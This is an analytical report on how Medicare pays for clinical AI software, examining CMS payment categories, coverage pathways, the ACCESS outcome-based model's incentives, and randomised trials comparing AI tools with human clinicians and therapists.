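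Medicare can overpay if it leaves a fee unchanged when software replaces staff. Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that Medicare could end up paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it.

CMS could instead pay according to how much the software helps patients, but it would need to know that before it set the price.

### Software as a medical service

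CMS finalised its 2027 outpatient payment rule on 3 November 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*). According to Bettelheim, Medicare recognised "software as a medical service" as a payment category that month, though CMS is still working out what some AI services are worth and is asking the industry for advice.

CMS wanted the new name because its previous term, "software as a service", usually means cloud computing. The category covers software that analyses a patient's data to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. In July, CMS proposed applying the label to 36 billing codes, including codes for software that estimates fracture risk from CT scans or looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

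CMS proposed to move 21 of the 36 codes to a payment track for services too new to have much claims data. Medicare would pay $21 to $900 per use for software on this track, roughly what it paid in 2026. For software already on the track, CMS proposed to keep the current rates for another year instead of recalculating them from claims, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR).

CMS called the change an interim step. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Palmer that it "definitely doesn't expand" payment for AI. The change's main benefit is that CMS can examine these products together. But more claims data won't solve the pricing problem, because claims record how often hospitals use the software and what they charge, but not whether a patient with a high fracture score took the right drug and avoided a broken hip.

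CMS also proposed to treat ten analyses of laboratory data as software. Medicare would pay hospitals from $401 for an analysis of cancer genes to $15,000 for a search of a patient's genes for harmful mutations. These payments would move from the laboratory budget to the outpatient budget, so patients could owe part of the cost of tests that had been free to them. CMS argues that it should pay for an algorithm the same way whether the data come from a scanner or a laboratory.

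That is reasonable for payment, but it may weaken quality control. Annie Scrimenti, a consultant who used to work for a molecular pathology association, warns that software-only tests might not clearly fall under either federal laboratory rules or FDA oversight. Medicare could then pay thousands of dollars for an analysis whose accuracy no regulator has checked.

### Separate fees and overuse

Under the proposal, Medicare would pay the full software fee even when a hospital billed it alongside another service, but CMS also asked whether it should pay less in such cases. The answer matters a great deal to software makers. Most clinical algorithms analyse a scan or test the hospital is already billing for, so a discount would apply almost every time.

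The AI Healthcare Coalition, an industry group, supports separate payment and told Palmer it would "strongly oppose" a significant cut. Device and technology companies want to go further, with a dedicated payment system for FDA-authorized algorithms. MedPAC, the independent agency that advises Congress on Medicare, has cautioned that separate payment could lead to overuse.

Medicare can lose money by paying separately for software, but hospitals may not use the software otherwise. Suppose software costs a hospital $30 per scan, Medicare pays the hospital an extra $100 per scan for using it, and using it on 100 scans prevents one admission that would have cost Medicare $8,000. Medicare pays $10,000 to save $8,000, while the hospital makes $7,000. If Medicare includes the software in the scan fee instead, the hospital would have to spend $3,000 for no extra income, so it probably won't use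 the software, even though doing so would save $5,000 overall.

A separate fee of $50 would leave both Medicare and the hospital better off. Medicare would pay $5,000 to save $8,000, and the hospital would make $2,000. But CMS can't work out that price without knowing how many admissions the software prevents. Even at $50, the hospital would profit from running the software on patients it can't help.

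Makers can fairly argue that unreliable payment steers AI toward the wrong uses. Health systems have put administrative uses first because the financial return is more dependable, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis that Bettelheim cites. PHTI makes a similar complaint in its October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, but blames fee-for-service payment itself. One of its examples is AI scribes, which write a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. After some clinics and emergency departments introduced a scribe, visits billed at the highest level of complexity rose by 5% and those at the next level by 7%. Billing rose by an average of $1,004 per doctor per month, according to Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*.

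For 1,000 doctors, that would come to about $12 million a year. Some of it may be for work that doctors had always done but hadn't written down, which would make the new bills more accurate than the old ones. Payers still spend more, and patients don't necessarily get more care. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but thinks the long-term savings will be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

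PHTI sees more promise in AI that does clinical work, because it could reach patients who currently get too little treatment. Its October roadmap covers evidence, coverage, payment and the delivery of care, which makes sense because a better payment formula won't help much if nobody knows which products work. Lee Fleisher, a former chief medical officer of CMS, expects the agency to look for savings in later care and let doctors share them, because it can't afford a separate fee for every tool.

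### Breakthrough devices and the RAPID pathway

CMS has become stricter about add-on payments for new technologies. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per admission, so the hospital normally bears the cost of an expensive new device. To encourage adoption, Medicare pays extra for some new technologies. Makers usually have to show that their product is a substantial clinical improvement over the alternatives, but devices that the FDA had designated as "breakthroughs" could skip this requirement.

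The FDA gives this designation to devices that promise better treatment or diagnosis of a serious condition. A maker can receive it before its main clinical study begins, so the designation isn't evidence that patients do better. CMS ended the exemption in its inpatient rule, released on 31 July 2026 (HFMA, *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* reports that applicants must show substantial clinical improvement for every technology, starting with applications for fiscal year 2028. CMS proposed a similar change for outpatient care.

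AI products can still get add-on payments. In the same inpatient rule, CMS approved up to $137.53 per case for BriefCase-Triage, which analyses CT scans and flags findings that may be urgent.

While it closed this shortcut, CMS was preparing a faster route to coverage for device makers willing to collect better evidence. Medicare usually takes nine to twelve months to make a national coverage decision. Under the RAPID pathway, CMS would propose coverage on the day the FDA authorizes the device and aim to finish the decision 60 days later for class II devices and 90 days later for class III. ACR's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026) describes the procedure, which CMS published for comment in August 2026.

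The maker has to involve both the FDA and CMS before it applies to start its main study. The study must include Medicare patients, who are often missing from trials because they are older and have several illnesses. The two agencies agree on which health outcomes the study will measure, and the device has to improve them. If the evidence has gaps, CMS may pay only while the maker collects more data in an approved study.

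This is a much higher standard than most AI devices have met. ACR notes that makers of imaging AI would need to show clinical outcomes, not just better diagnosis, which may be hard. Few existing products could use the pathway anyway. It is open only to breakthrough devices going through De Novo or premarket approval, while nearly all AI devices come through 510(k). CMS also excludes devices already on sale. The product must fit a benefit category that Medicare can pay for separately, which rules out software whose cost is already part of another fee.

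RAPID is also an awkward fit for software that replaces a clinician. If a program gave the same results as a doctor at half the price, a study comparing the two would find no improvement in health, so the program would seem to fail. It could pass if the study compared it with no treatment, so the result depends heavily on which comparison the agencies accept.

A maker can withdraw before CMS proposes a decision, for instance because its data are insufficient, and seek coverage from a regional contractor instead. The published decisions will therefore probably give too favorable a picture of the products that entered. CMS intends to name the participants publicly, which would at least let outsiders count the ones that dropped out.

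### Better than which care?

In November 2026 CMS issued an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. Bettelheim describes it as calling for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. CMS acknowledges that AI can invent facts, treat some groups unfairly and expose private data. It wants to weigh those risks against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors in current care.

Participants in PHTI's workshop also wanted AI compared with the care people actually get today, but that care ranges from weekly appointments with a good specialist to none at all.

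Suppose Medicare covers 1,000 people with high blood pressure in one region. Of these, 600 see a clinician regularly, and 50% of them have their blood pressure under control. The other 400 have no regular care, and 20% of them have it under control. With software, 40% of either group would have it under control.

| | Under control: 600 with a clinician | Under control: 400 without regular care | Total |
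|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Software replaces all clinicians | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Software only for people without care | 300 | 160 | 460 |

Replacing every clinician with software is "better than today" in that 20 more people overall have their blood pressure under control, even though 60 fewer of the clinicians' patients do. Comparing the software with no care is fair only for the 400 people who have none. Keeping the clinicians and adding software where care is missing gives the best result, but it also costs the most because Medicare keeps paying the clinicians.

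Stephanie Carlton, CMS's deputy administrator and chief clinical AI officer, said she hopes to have seen by December 2028 that technology can have a "massively deflationary impact" on health costs. She also spoke of AI that manages total costs while it "either holds quality constant or dramatically improves it", as Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* reports. Constant quality is a lower standard than "better than today". CMS would probably test for it with a non-inferiority margin, which slightly worse software could meet.

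Medicare also affects the quality of current care. In July, CMS proposed cutting the basic rates it uses to calculate doctors' fees by between 1.2% and 1.7% for 2027, according to the AMA. The AMA lobbies for higher fees, but Medicare's trustees also warn that fees aren't keeping up with doctors' costs. Unless something changes, they expect access to doctors who accept Medicare to become a significant problem in the long term. If that happens, software will look better each year when compared with current care, even if the software doesn't improve. CMS could avoid this by comparing new products with a fixed level of care, such as the care that patients with a regular doctor received in 2026.

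The choice of measure also matters. Suppose people with new symptoms wait three weeks for a doctor, who misses a serious illness in 2 of every 1,000. Software answers immediately but misses 3 in 1,000. The software is better on delay and worse on errors, and whether patients gain overall depends on how much harm the waiting does. NICE would try to express both effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

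The extra error would also be hard to detect, because a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Carlton wants to collect only the data necessary to show that the technology works and isn't causing harm, so that reporting doesn't become an industry of its own. That would spare clinics a lot of paperwork, but a short list of measures could easily leave out a rare harm like this one.

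### Autonomy in stages and payment by outcome

CMS plans to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy if the evidence supports it. This order is sensible as long as the early stages show what the software would do on its own. One way to do this is to have the software record its decision before the clinician sees the case, then count how many of its decisions the clinician changed and how many of those would have caused harm if left unchanged.

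Some clinical tasks may look safer to automate than they are. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president who now works for the AI company Aidoc, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a routine prescription refill with a new tremor. A doctor can see that the refill may no longer be safe, but software with only the patient's records can't. Counting how often clinicians correct the software would reveal this problem only if they still met the patient and didn't just approve refills on a screen.

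Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine argued at the same event that doctors shouldn't have to review every decision, especially in areas such as image analysis where AI has already performed well. She wants to know when a clinician's involvement improves results and when it gets in the way. A trial could answer this for a given task by randomly assigning cases to software with review or software alone. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, wants AI to meet the same evidence standards as other treatments. Doctors have an interest in keeping the work, but payers would also benefit from that standard.

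The roadmap also includes paying for results in AI-supported chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. Some results take much longer to appear than others: blood pressure changes within months, while screening prevents deaths years later. A payer that wants to settle its bills annually therefore has to reward something it can count sooner, such as the number of people screened. A company could then earn its full payment with software that finds no more treatable disease than the old method.

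CMS wants to test other payment arrangements with states through Medicaid, and to expand ACCESS, its outcome-based payment scheme for chronic conditions, to primary care. Primary care will be harder to pay for by outcome, because much of it is working out what is wrong with patients, and those without a diagnosis don't yet have a measurement on which to set a target.

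## Medicare's ACCESS model: fixed payments tied to outcomes

ACCESS pays organisations a fixed amount per patient to manage a chronic condition for a year, and pays less if too few of their patients improve. CMS started the ten-year programme on 5 July 2026. The organisations decide how much care comes from clinicians and how much from software, so patients depend heavily on the payment rules to reward good care.

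*Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025), written by two of the officials responsible for the model, argues that paying for each activity can limit innovation and increase costs. In the *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, CMS shares PHTI's concern that paying for software by fee-for-service could drive up spending. It adds that private Medicare plans and groups that share in savings often pick a single vendor for each condition.

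### Who can join, and what they have to show

Any organisation that can bill Medicare for doctors' services may apply, except laboratories and equipment suppliers. Participants include virtual clinics, makers of wearable devices and app developers, all enrolled as Medicare providers, according to *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026). Patients must be in Original Medicare, the government's own insurance, not a private Medicare Advantage plan. They sign up voluntarily, keep their other doctors and can leave after 90 days.

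Each participant must name a doctor, who can be a contractor, as medical director. The director approves the clinical policies and a safety plan, monitors results and is responsible for the quality of care. The application rules don't limit how many patients one director can cover, and they don't require the director to review individual treatment decisions. CMS explicitly allows services in which software delivers the treatment and a clinician supervises. State licensing laws and FDA rules still apply, so joining ACCESS doesn't authorize software to prescribe.

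A company needs no trial evidence to enter the model. On the application form, it reports how many patients with each condition it treated in the past year, and it can write "N/A" if it treated none. It also describes its technology in at most 1,000 characters. CMS checks that the application is complete and that the company is eligible and has no history of fraud or similar problems. The care must follow recognised guidelines, but the company doesn't have to show that its own version has worked.

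### What $180 buys

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rates until the end of 2027:

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heart and metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Heart, kidney and metabolic | People with diabetes, moderate kidney disease or diseased arteries | $420 | $210 |
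| Musculoskeletal | People with pain lasting over three months | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays separately for drugs, laboratory tests and scans, so a company that meets its weight targets with an expensive drug doesn't pay for it.

CMS set the rates low on purpose. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre running ACCESS, said the rates require participants to use technology efficiently, as Payerchin reports.

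ACCESS pays a company $180 a year to treat a patient's depression. A brief course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with six to eight sessions, would fit within that amount only if each session cost $30 or less. If a session cost Medicare $100 (an assumed price), the course would cost $600 to $800, more than three times the ACCESS rate. ACCESS also pays the patient's regular doctor about $30 to review an update from the company and write a brief note. The doctor can collect up to about $100 a year for these reviews, over half of what the company receives for treating the patient.

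Providers have objected to the payment rate. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* quotes Anh Kremer, an executive at Sagent Behavioral Health in Minnesota, who welcomed ACCESS until she saw the payments. Clinics benefit from higher fees, but Kremer's complaint is reasonable for a service built around therapists. The rate will mostly suit companies that employ few of them. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* also objects that payments don't rise for sicker patients.

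### The formula for 1,000 patients

Suppose a company treats 1,000 people with depression for their first year. Medicare pays $144 of the $180 rate, and the patient pays the other $36 unless the company chooses not to collect it. Medicare pays $12 a month for the first six months and holds back the other $72 until the year is over, according to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026).

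The company earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet their targets. If fewer do, Medicare multiplies its share by the success rate divided by 50%. For example, if 40% meet their targets, the company gets 40/50, or 80%, of Medicare's share, which is $115,200 instead of $144,000. Medicare has already paid $72,000, so it releases another $43,200.

A second cut applies if more than 10% of patients start certain kinds of care with other providers. If 20% do, 80% avoid such care, so Medicare would pay 80/90 of its share, a cut of 11%, or $16,000. Medicare applies only the larger of the two cuts, so this company loses $28,800.

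The outcome cut stops at 50%, and neither cut touches the patient's $36:

| Patients who meet their targets | Medicare pays, per patient | Total if the patient also pays |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | $144 | $180 |
| 400 | $115.20 | $151.20 |
| 300 | $86.40 | $122.40 |
| 250 or fewer | $72 | $108 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 earns the company $288. Outside that range, another success earns nothing, so a company with 550 successes gets no extra payment for helping the other 450 patients, and a company with 150 earns as much as one with 250. But CMS can remove companies with poor results and plans to publish each company's outcomes, so companies still have some reason to do better.

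### Improvement that would have happened anyway

A patient who starts with a PHQ-9 depression score of 10 or more must improve by at least 5 points to count as a success. A drop from 18 to 13 is enough, although 13 is still high enough to qualify for the programme. CMS considers 5 points the smallest meaningful improvement, not the goal of treatment. It is also slightly less than the change of about 6 points needed to rule out measurement error in one person's score.

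CMS measures change from each patient's starting score so that companies have less reason to avoid people who are far from healthy. But a company also gets credit for any improvement, whatever caused it. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then recover without treatment. Others improve because their regular doctor prescribes an antidepressant.

REEACT, the British trial of computerised therapy, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its comparison group had ordinary GP care, so the trial doesn't measure recovery without treatment. The comparison is still relevant because ACCESS patients can also get ordinary care, and the company gets credit for the effects of that care.

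The GP-only patients improved by about 7 points in four months. Assuming individual changes had a standard deviation of 6 points, about 63% improved by 5 points or more. About a quarter of trial participants dropped out, and ACCESS counts dropouts as failures. That would reduce the success rate to 47%, so a company whose software had no effect would still receive close to full payment.

The requirement is harder to meet than this because patients must also meet a target on the GAD-7, a seven-question form for anxiety. Those who start at 10 or more have to improve by 4 points, and the rest have to stay below 10. If 80% of the patients who meet the depression target also meet this one, the useless software's success rate would be 38%. Medicare would then pay about $109 of the $144 per patient, and only the remaining $35 would depend on the company making patients better.

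That is too little to pay for much human help. In the telephone trial that followed REEACT, regular calls improved scores by 1.9 points. On the same assumptions, the calls would raise the success rate from 38% to about 45% and Medicare's payment by about $19 per patient. A full set took at least an hour and a half, so the calls would pay for themselves only if the caller cost the company less than about $13 an hour. Calls might also reduce dropout, which would make them worth more, and conversational AI could make them much cheaper.

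Companies also have some choice about when to take the final score. CMS originally required final results at the end of the year, even from patients who had already met their targets, to make sure improvements lasted. It now accepts a final depression score up to 180 days early, and a success still counts if the patient later gets worse.

Suppose a patient who hasn't improved has a 20% chance of scoring 5 points lower on any one occasion. Over five independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one such score would be 67%. Scores from the same person are correlated, so the advantage would be smaller, but a company that asks often can still choose a day with a favorable score. CMS will see the later scores and can use them in audits.

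### Blood pressure targets

Blood pressure is harder to manipulate than the PHQ-9 depression score. CMS requires the average of at least three blood pressure readings transmitted by an approved cuff, and it forbids entering them by hand. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 themselves, and the company treating them can administer it.

To count as a success, a patient must finish with a systolic blood pressure below 130 mm Hg or lower it by at least 15. Patients in both heart and metabolic tracks must also meet a weight target, and some have targets for cholesterol or blood sugar. A patient who misses any target counts as a failure. If 70% of patients met the blood pressure target and 60% met the weight target, and the two were unrelated, only 42% would meet both.

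This all-or-nothing rule gives a company good reason to treat every condition on the list. It doesn't reward checking for dizziness or falls, and the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts that companies will neglect those checks. CMS says it will look for signs of overtreatment in claims and clinical data, and may remove companies that persistently overtreat.

### Dropouts and the choice of patients

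ACCESS counts dropouts as failures, which is one of its best features. A company can't improve its success rate by reporting only the patients who stayed, and it has a reason to keep patients involved. But if a company doesn't submit a patient's starting score within 60 days, CMS removes that patient from the programme, so people who lose interest in the first weeks may never be counted.

CMS also leaves out anyone who moves outside the area where the company is licensed or becomes ineligible during the year. People aged 66 or over become ineligible if they enter long-term nursing home care. Nursing home admission was one of the harms of New Hampshire's drug cap, but in ACCESS it would remove a patient from the company's results instead of counting against the company. Suicidal thoughts also disqualify people from the depression track. If CMS applies that rule after enrolment as well, the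 success rate will exclude some of the worst outcomes.

A company can't refuse to treat a whole condition within its track, although it can ask CMS to approve extra exclusions for patient safety. It can advertise directly to patients and may aim its ads at people likely to improve with little help, because the flat payment makes those patients the most profitable.

CMS excludes people with psychosis, bipolar I disorder, or moderate to severe dementia from the depression track. The exclusion is sensible for a service that may consist mostly of software, but it means good results in ACCESS wouldn't show that the software is safe for those patients.

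### The cost of sending a patient elsewhere

CMS created the second cut to avoid paying twice for the same care. For depression, the list of substitute services includes psychiatric evaluations, digital mental health treatment and the start of care that a family doctor and a psychiatrist manage together. CMS originally listed psychotherapy sessions too but later removed them, so a patient can keep seeing a therapist without counting against the company. But psychiatrists and therapists normally begin with an evaluation, so a patient who starts seeing a new one will often count against the company.

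In the 1,000-patient example, 100 patients can start listed care without a penalty. If the company has met its outcome target, each additional patient who starts listed care costs it $160, more than the $144 Medicare pays for treating that patient all year. CMS requires companies to refer patients who need care the companies don't offer, but this company would lose money by doing so.

The allowance looks small for a depression service. In the telephone trial, 36% of patients who got calls were still depressed after four months, and many of them would have had good reason to see someone else.

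The penalty mostly affects companies with good results. A company with a 40% success rate already faces a 20% outcome cut, and the penalty doesn't exceed that until more than 280 patients have started listed care. Until then, referrals cost the company nothing, and it gains $288 if a new therapist helps one of those patients meet the targets.

### What the control group can show

As another safeguard, CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for differences between patients. These figures may be more informative than the payments, because natural recovery affects every company's patients and should largely cancel out in comparisons between companies if the adjustment works. Participants must also try to send the patient's regular doctor a care plan at the start, a summary at the end and an update if the patient needs more intensive care.

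CMS has also built a randomised trial into the programme. When a company checks whether someone is eligible for a track, CMS can assign that person to a control group. In the first year, this happens to about one person in ten. People in the control group can't join that track for 12 months, but they keep all their ordinary Medicare benefits. An independent evaluator will use claims, surveys and other data to compare the groups' costs, health and use of care. Medicare had no such comparison when it changed hospital payment nationwide in 1983.

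The trial can measure the effect of the whole programme much more precisely than the effect of one company. Suppose 100,000 people apply to join a track, and 20% of them would normally be hospitalised within a year. With 10,000 people in the control group, the evaluator could estimate the effect on hospital admissions to within about 0.8 percentage points. For a single company with 1,000 applicants and 100 controls, the estimate would be accurate only to within about 8 points, so the evaluator could easily miss one harmful product among many harmless ones.

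Estimating an effect on depression scores takes fewer people. With the same 900 patients and 100 controls, and a standard deviation of 6 points, the evaluator could estimate the effect to within about 1.2 points. But people in the control group don't report scores to a company, so the evaluator would have to survey them and get most of them to answer.

Even a precise result wouldn't show whether software can replace a therapist, because the trial compares access to the programme with ordinary Medicare care, which for some people means no treatment for depression. Harms that take more than a year to appear, possibly including a rise in strokes, will also be hard to detect, because people in the control group can join the programme after 12 months. CMS may also shrink or drop the control group in later years.

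CMS may make ACCESS permanent if it improves quality without raising costs, or lowers costs without harming quality, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency's actuaries have to certify the finding. Requiring that quality not be harmed is in effect a non-inferiority test, but CMS's published rules don't set a margin.

### TEMPO and devices without authorization

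CMS doesn't ask participants for trials and leaves it to the FDA to check their devices. The FDA's TEMPO pilot relaxes that check for some products by letting makers ask the agency not to enforce the usual authorization requirement while ACCESS participants use their devices. The FDA took statements of interest until early March 2026 (Hethcoat, 2026, *CMS ACCESS Model Update*). Cadence's blood pressure software is in the pilot.

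The maker discusses with the FDA how it will limit the risks and collect data on the device's performance. Patients must give extra consent after learning that the device is part of a pilot and that some of their data will go to the FDA. The maker can later use the data to apply for authorization.

A company that has never run a trial could therefore treat patients with software that the FDA hasn't authorized. The medical director and the safety plan would matter much more than they do for an established treatment. This risk may be acceptable in a small pilot that produces good evidence, but the ACCESS control group won't provide enough evidence about individual devices. CMS assigns people to ACCESS or ordinary care, not to a particular device, so a company's patients may do well because of its nurses rather than its device. A device maker could solve this by working with a company in ACCESS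 to randomly assign patients to care with or without the device.

### Expansion before results

By April 2026 CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), a society for clinicians in long-term care. Later reports put the number accepted for the launch at 160 (Payerchin) and the number taking part at nearly 200 (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*).

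In September CMS announced four more tracks, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they start in spring 2027. CMS will also pay for a longer period of care for musculoskeletal pain.

CMS couldn't have had final results when it announced the new tracks. Even a patient who joined on the first day can't have a final depression score before January 2027, and the first full year of care ends that July. At the September event, Sutton instead described a woman in her seventies who mentioned during a routine wellness check that she hadn't measured her blood pressure. She measured it during the call, and the reading alerted her nurses, who restarted her medication. The story suggests how technology can help between visits, but that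 help also depends on nurses being available to respond.

Other payers may adopt the formula before CMS knows whether it works. Private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to use similar payments, and *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that officials want payers to align their methods. CMS has published a model contract and computer code to help them. An insurer can copy these without setting up a control group, but then it couldn't tell how many of the patients who improved would have improved anyway.

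## Trials that compare AI with the care it would replace

To learn whether software can do a therapist's job, researchers have to give some patients the software and others a therapist. The ACCESS control group doesn't provide this comparison, and few researchers have made it. Most trials of AI either add it to a clinician's work or compare it with no treatment.

### One radiologist instead of two

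In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so MASAI didn't test AI working alone.

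*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results, which concern interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's non-inferiority test. These rates amount to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce, though headlines described it as a 12% reduction. Counts of that size are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

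In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer screen readings, or roughly 1,120 per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. They found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Epocrates reports that standard reading found 73.8% of cancers. Together with the other figures, this implies that radiologists found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. With AI, they found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die when radiologists use AI.

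MASAI is still the best evidence that AI can take over part of a clinician's work. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, thinks the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other tasks. But the saving depends on having two radiologists read each mammogram. American clinics usually have one, so a payer there would have to remove the only reader to cut labour costs.

### An app in place of a coach

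The Diabetes Prevention Program is an American diet and exercise course, normally led by a human coach, for people with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar that is high but not yet in the diabetic range. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025) referred overweight adults with prediabetes at random to either a human-led course or one led entirely by AI.

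*AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention App Provides Similar Results to Human-Led Program* (Gamble, 2025) reports that 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-led group had met a combined goal for weight, exercise and blood sugar after 12 months. The AI course was non-inferior, and this trial is the most direct test of substitution among those covered here.

The researchers compared referral to an AI course with referral to a human coach's course, and more people acted on the referral to AI. The Brighter Side of News' *A new kind of coach* reports that 93% of the AI group started their course, compared with 83% of the human group, and that 64% finished it, compared with about half. If everyone who met the goal had started the course, the success rate among starters was about 34% with AI and 38% with a coach. The AI course may therefore have been slightly less effective for those who started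 it, but made up for this because more people started. A payer that has to choose one course for everybody should care most about the overall result, though someone willing to attend a coach's course might do slightly worse with AI.

The trial also used a surrogate outcome. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes the app as reducing the risk of diabetes, but the trial counted people who reached benchmarks, not people who developed the disease. One benchmark was a drop of 0.2 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and some people would have a drop that size by chance. The trial had no untreated group, so the evidence that the course works at all comes from older research. Participants still valued contact with a person, according to EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention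 Coaching*.

The coach's job is unusually easy to hand over to AI because coaches follow a set curriculum and don't diagnose or prescribe. So there is good evidence for replacing coaches with AI, but very little for replacing doctors.

### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College that gives therapy by text. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list.

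Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% from their starting level among people with depression who used Therabot. In REEACT, they fell by roughly 40% among patients who received only ordinary GP care, though the two trials had different patients and lasted different lengths of time.

The proper measure is the difference between the Therabot group and the waiting list, but a payer can't use it to decide whether to replace a therapist because it contains no information about how a therapist's patients do. Suppose depression scores improve by 2 points for people who wait, 5 for people who use the software and 7 for people who see a therapist. A waiting-list trial would correctly find that the software adds 3 points. A payer would gain those 3 points per person by giving the software to people on the list,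 but lose 2 points per person by giving it to people who now see a therapist. If the therapist's patients improved by only 4 points, replacement would instead gain 1 point per person. The trial result would be 3 points in both cases.

Comparing the software's effect with the effect of therapy in older trials seldom works, because the participants differ. Heinz and colleagues recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, which attract people who are comfortable online and willing to try a chatbot. The waiting lists differ too. Someone who has been promised treatment in two months may put off looking for help elsewhere, which can make the waiting group do worse than similar people who never joined a trial, and so make the software look better. Participants also know which group they are in when they rate their own symptoms.

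### Chatbots against human therapy

Later trials have included human therapy, but a comparison with therapy can still be uninformative, as it was in the largest of these trials. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waiting list.

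On the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, Kai users improved by 2.17 points more than students in group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than students on the waiting list. The students in group therapy therefore did no better on anxiety than those who got no treatment. Either the therapy was a poor match for anxiety or something went wrong in delivering it, so this result shows little about how Kai would compare with therapy that works.

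The depression result is more useful. Kai users scored 2.0 points better on the PHQ-9 than students on the waiting list, about as much as regular phone calls added in the British telephone trial. *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports no significant difference between Kai and group therapy. Kai had no effect on post-traumatic stress. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, and students rated their own symptoms.

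Kai also includes a human support team that is available at all hours and gets an alert when the system detects acute distress, EurekAlert! reports. The researchers say Kai isn't a substitute for human treatment, even though Shoshani is the company's chief psychologist and has a reason to claim more.

Woebot, an earlier chatbot, was reported to be non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group after four weeks. But *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, notes that the trial reported no significance testing. Without a confidence interval to compare with a non-inferiority margin, the result shows only that the groups' averages looked similar.

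The British company Limbic compared AI with individual therapists in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. The 227 participants had a session with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which were which. About 74% of the sessions with Limbic's software scored higher than the top 10% of the therapists' sessions, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026).

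The ratings show that AI can write what expert clinicians recognise as good CBT, which is an impressive result about technique. But each person had one text session, there were only six therapists, and typing takes away much of what therapists normally use. Nobody measured whether the AI's patients improved more than the therapists' patients. A course of therapy also depends on people coming back, and the older programs failed to retain them.

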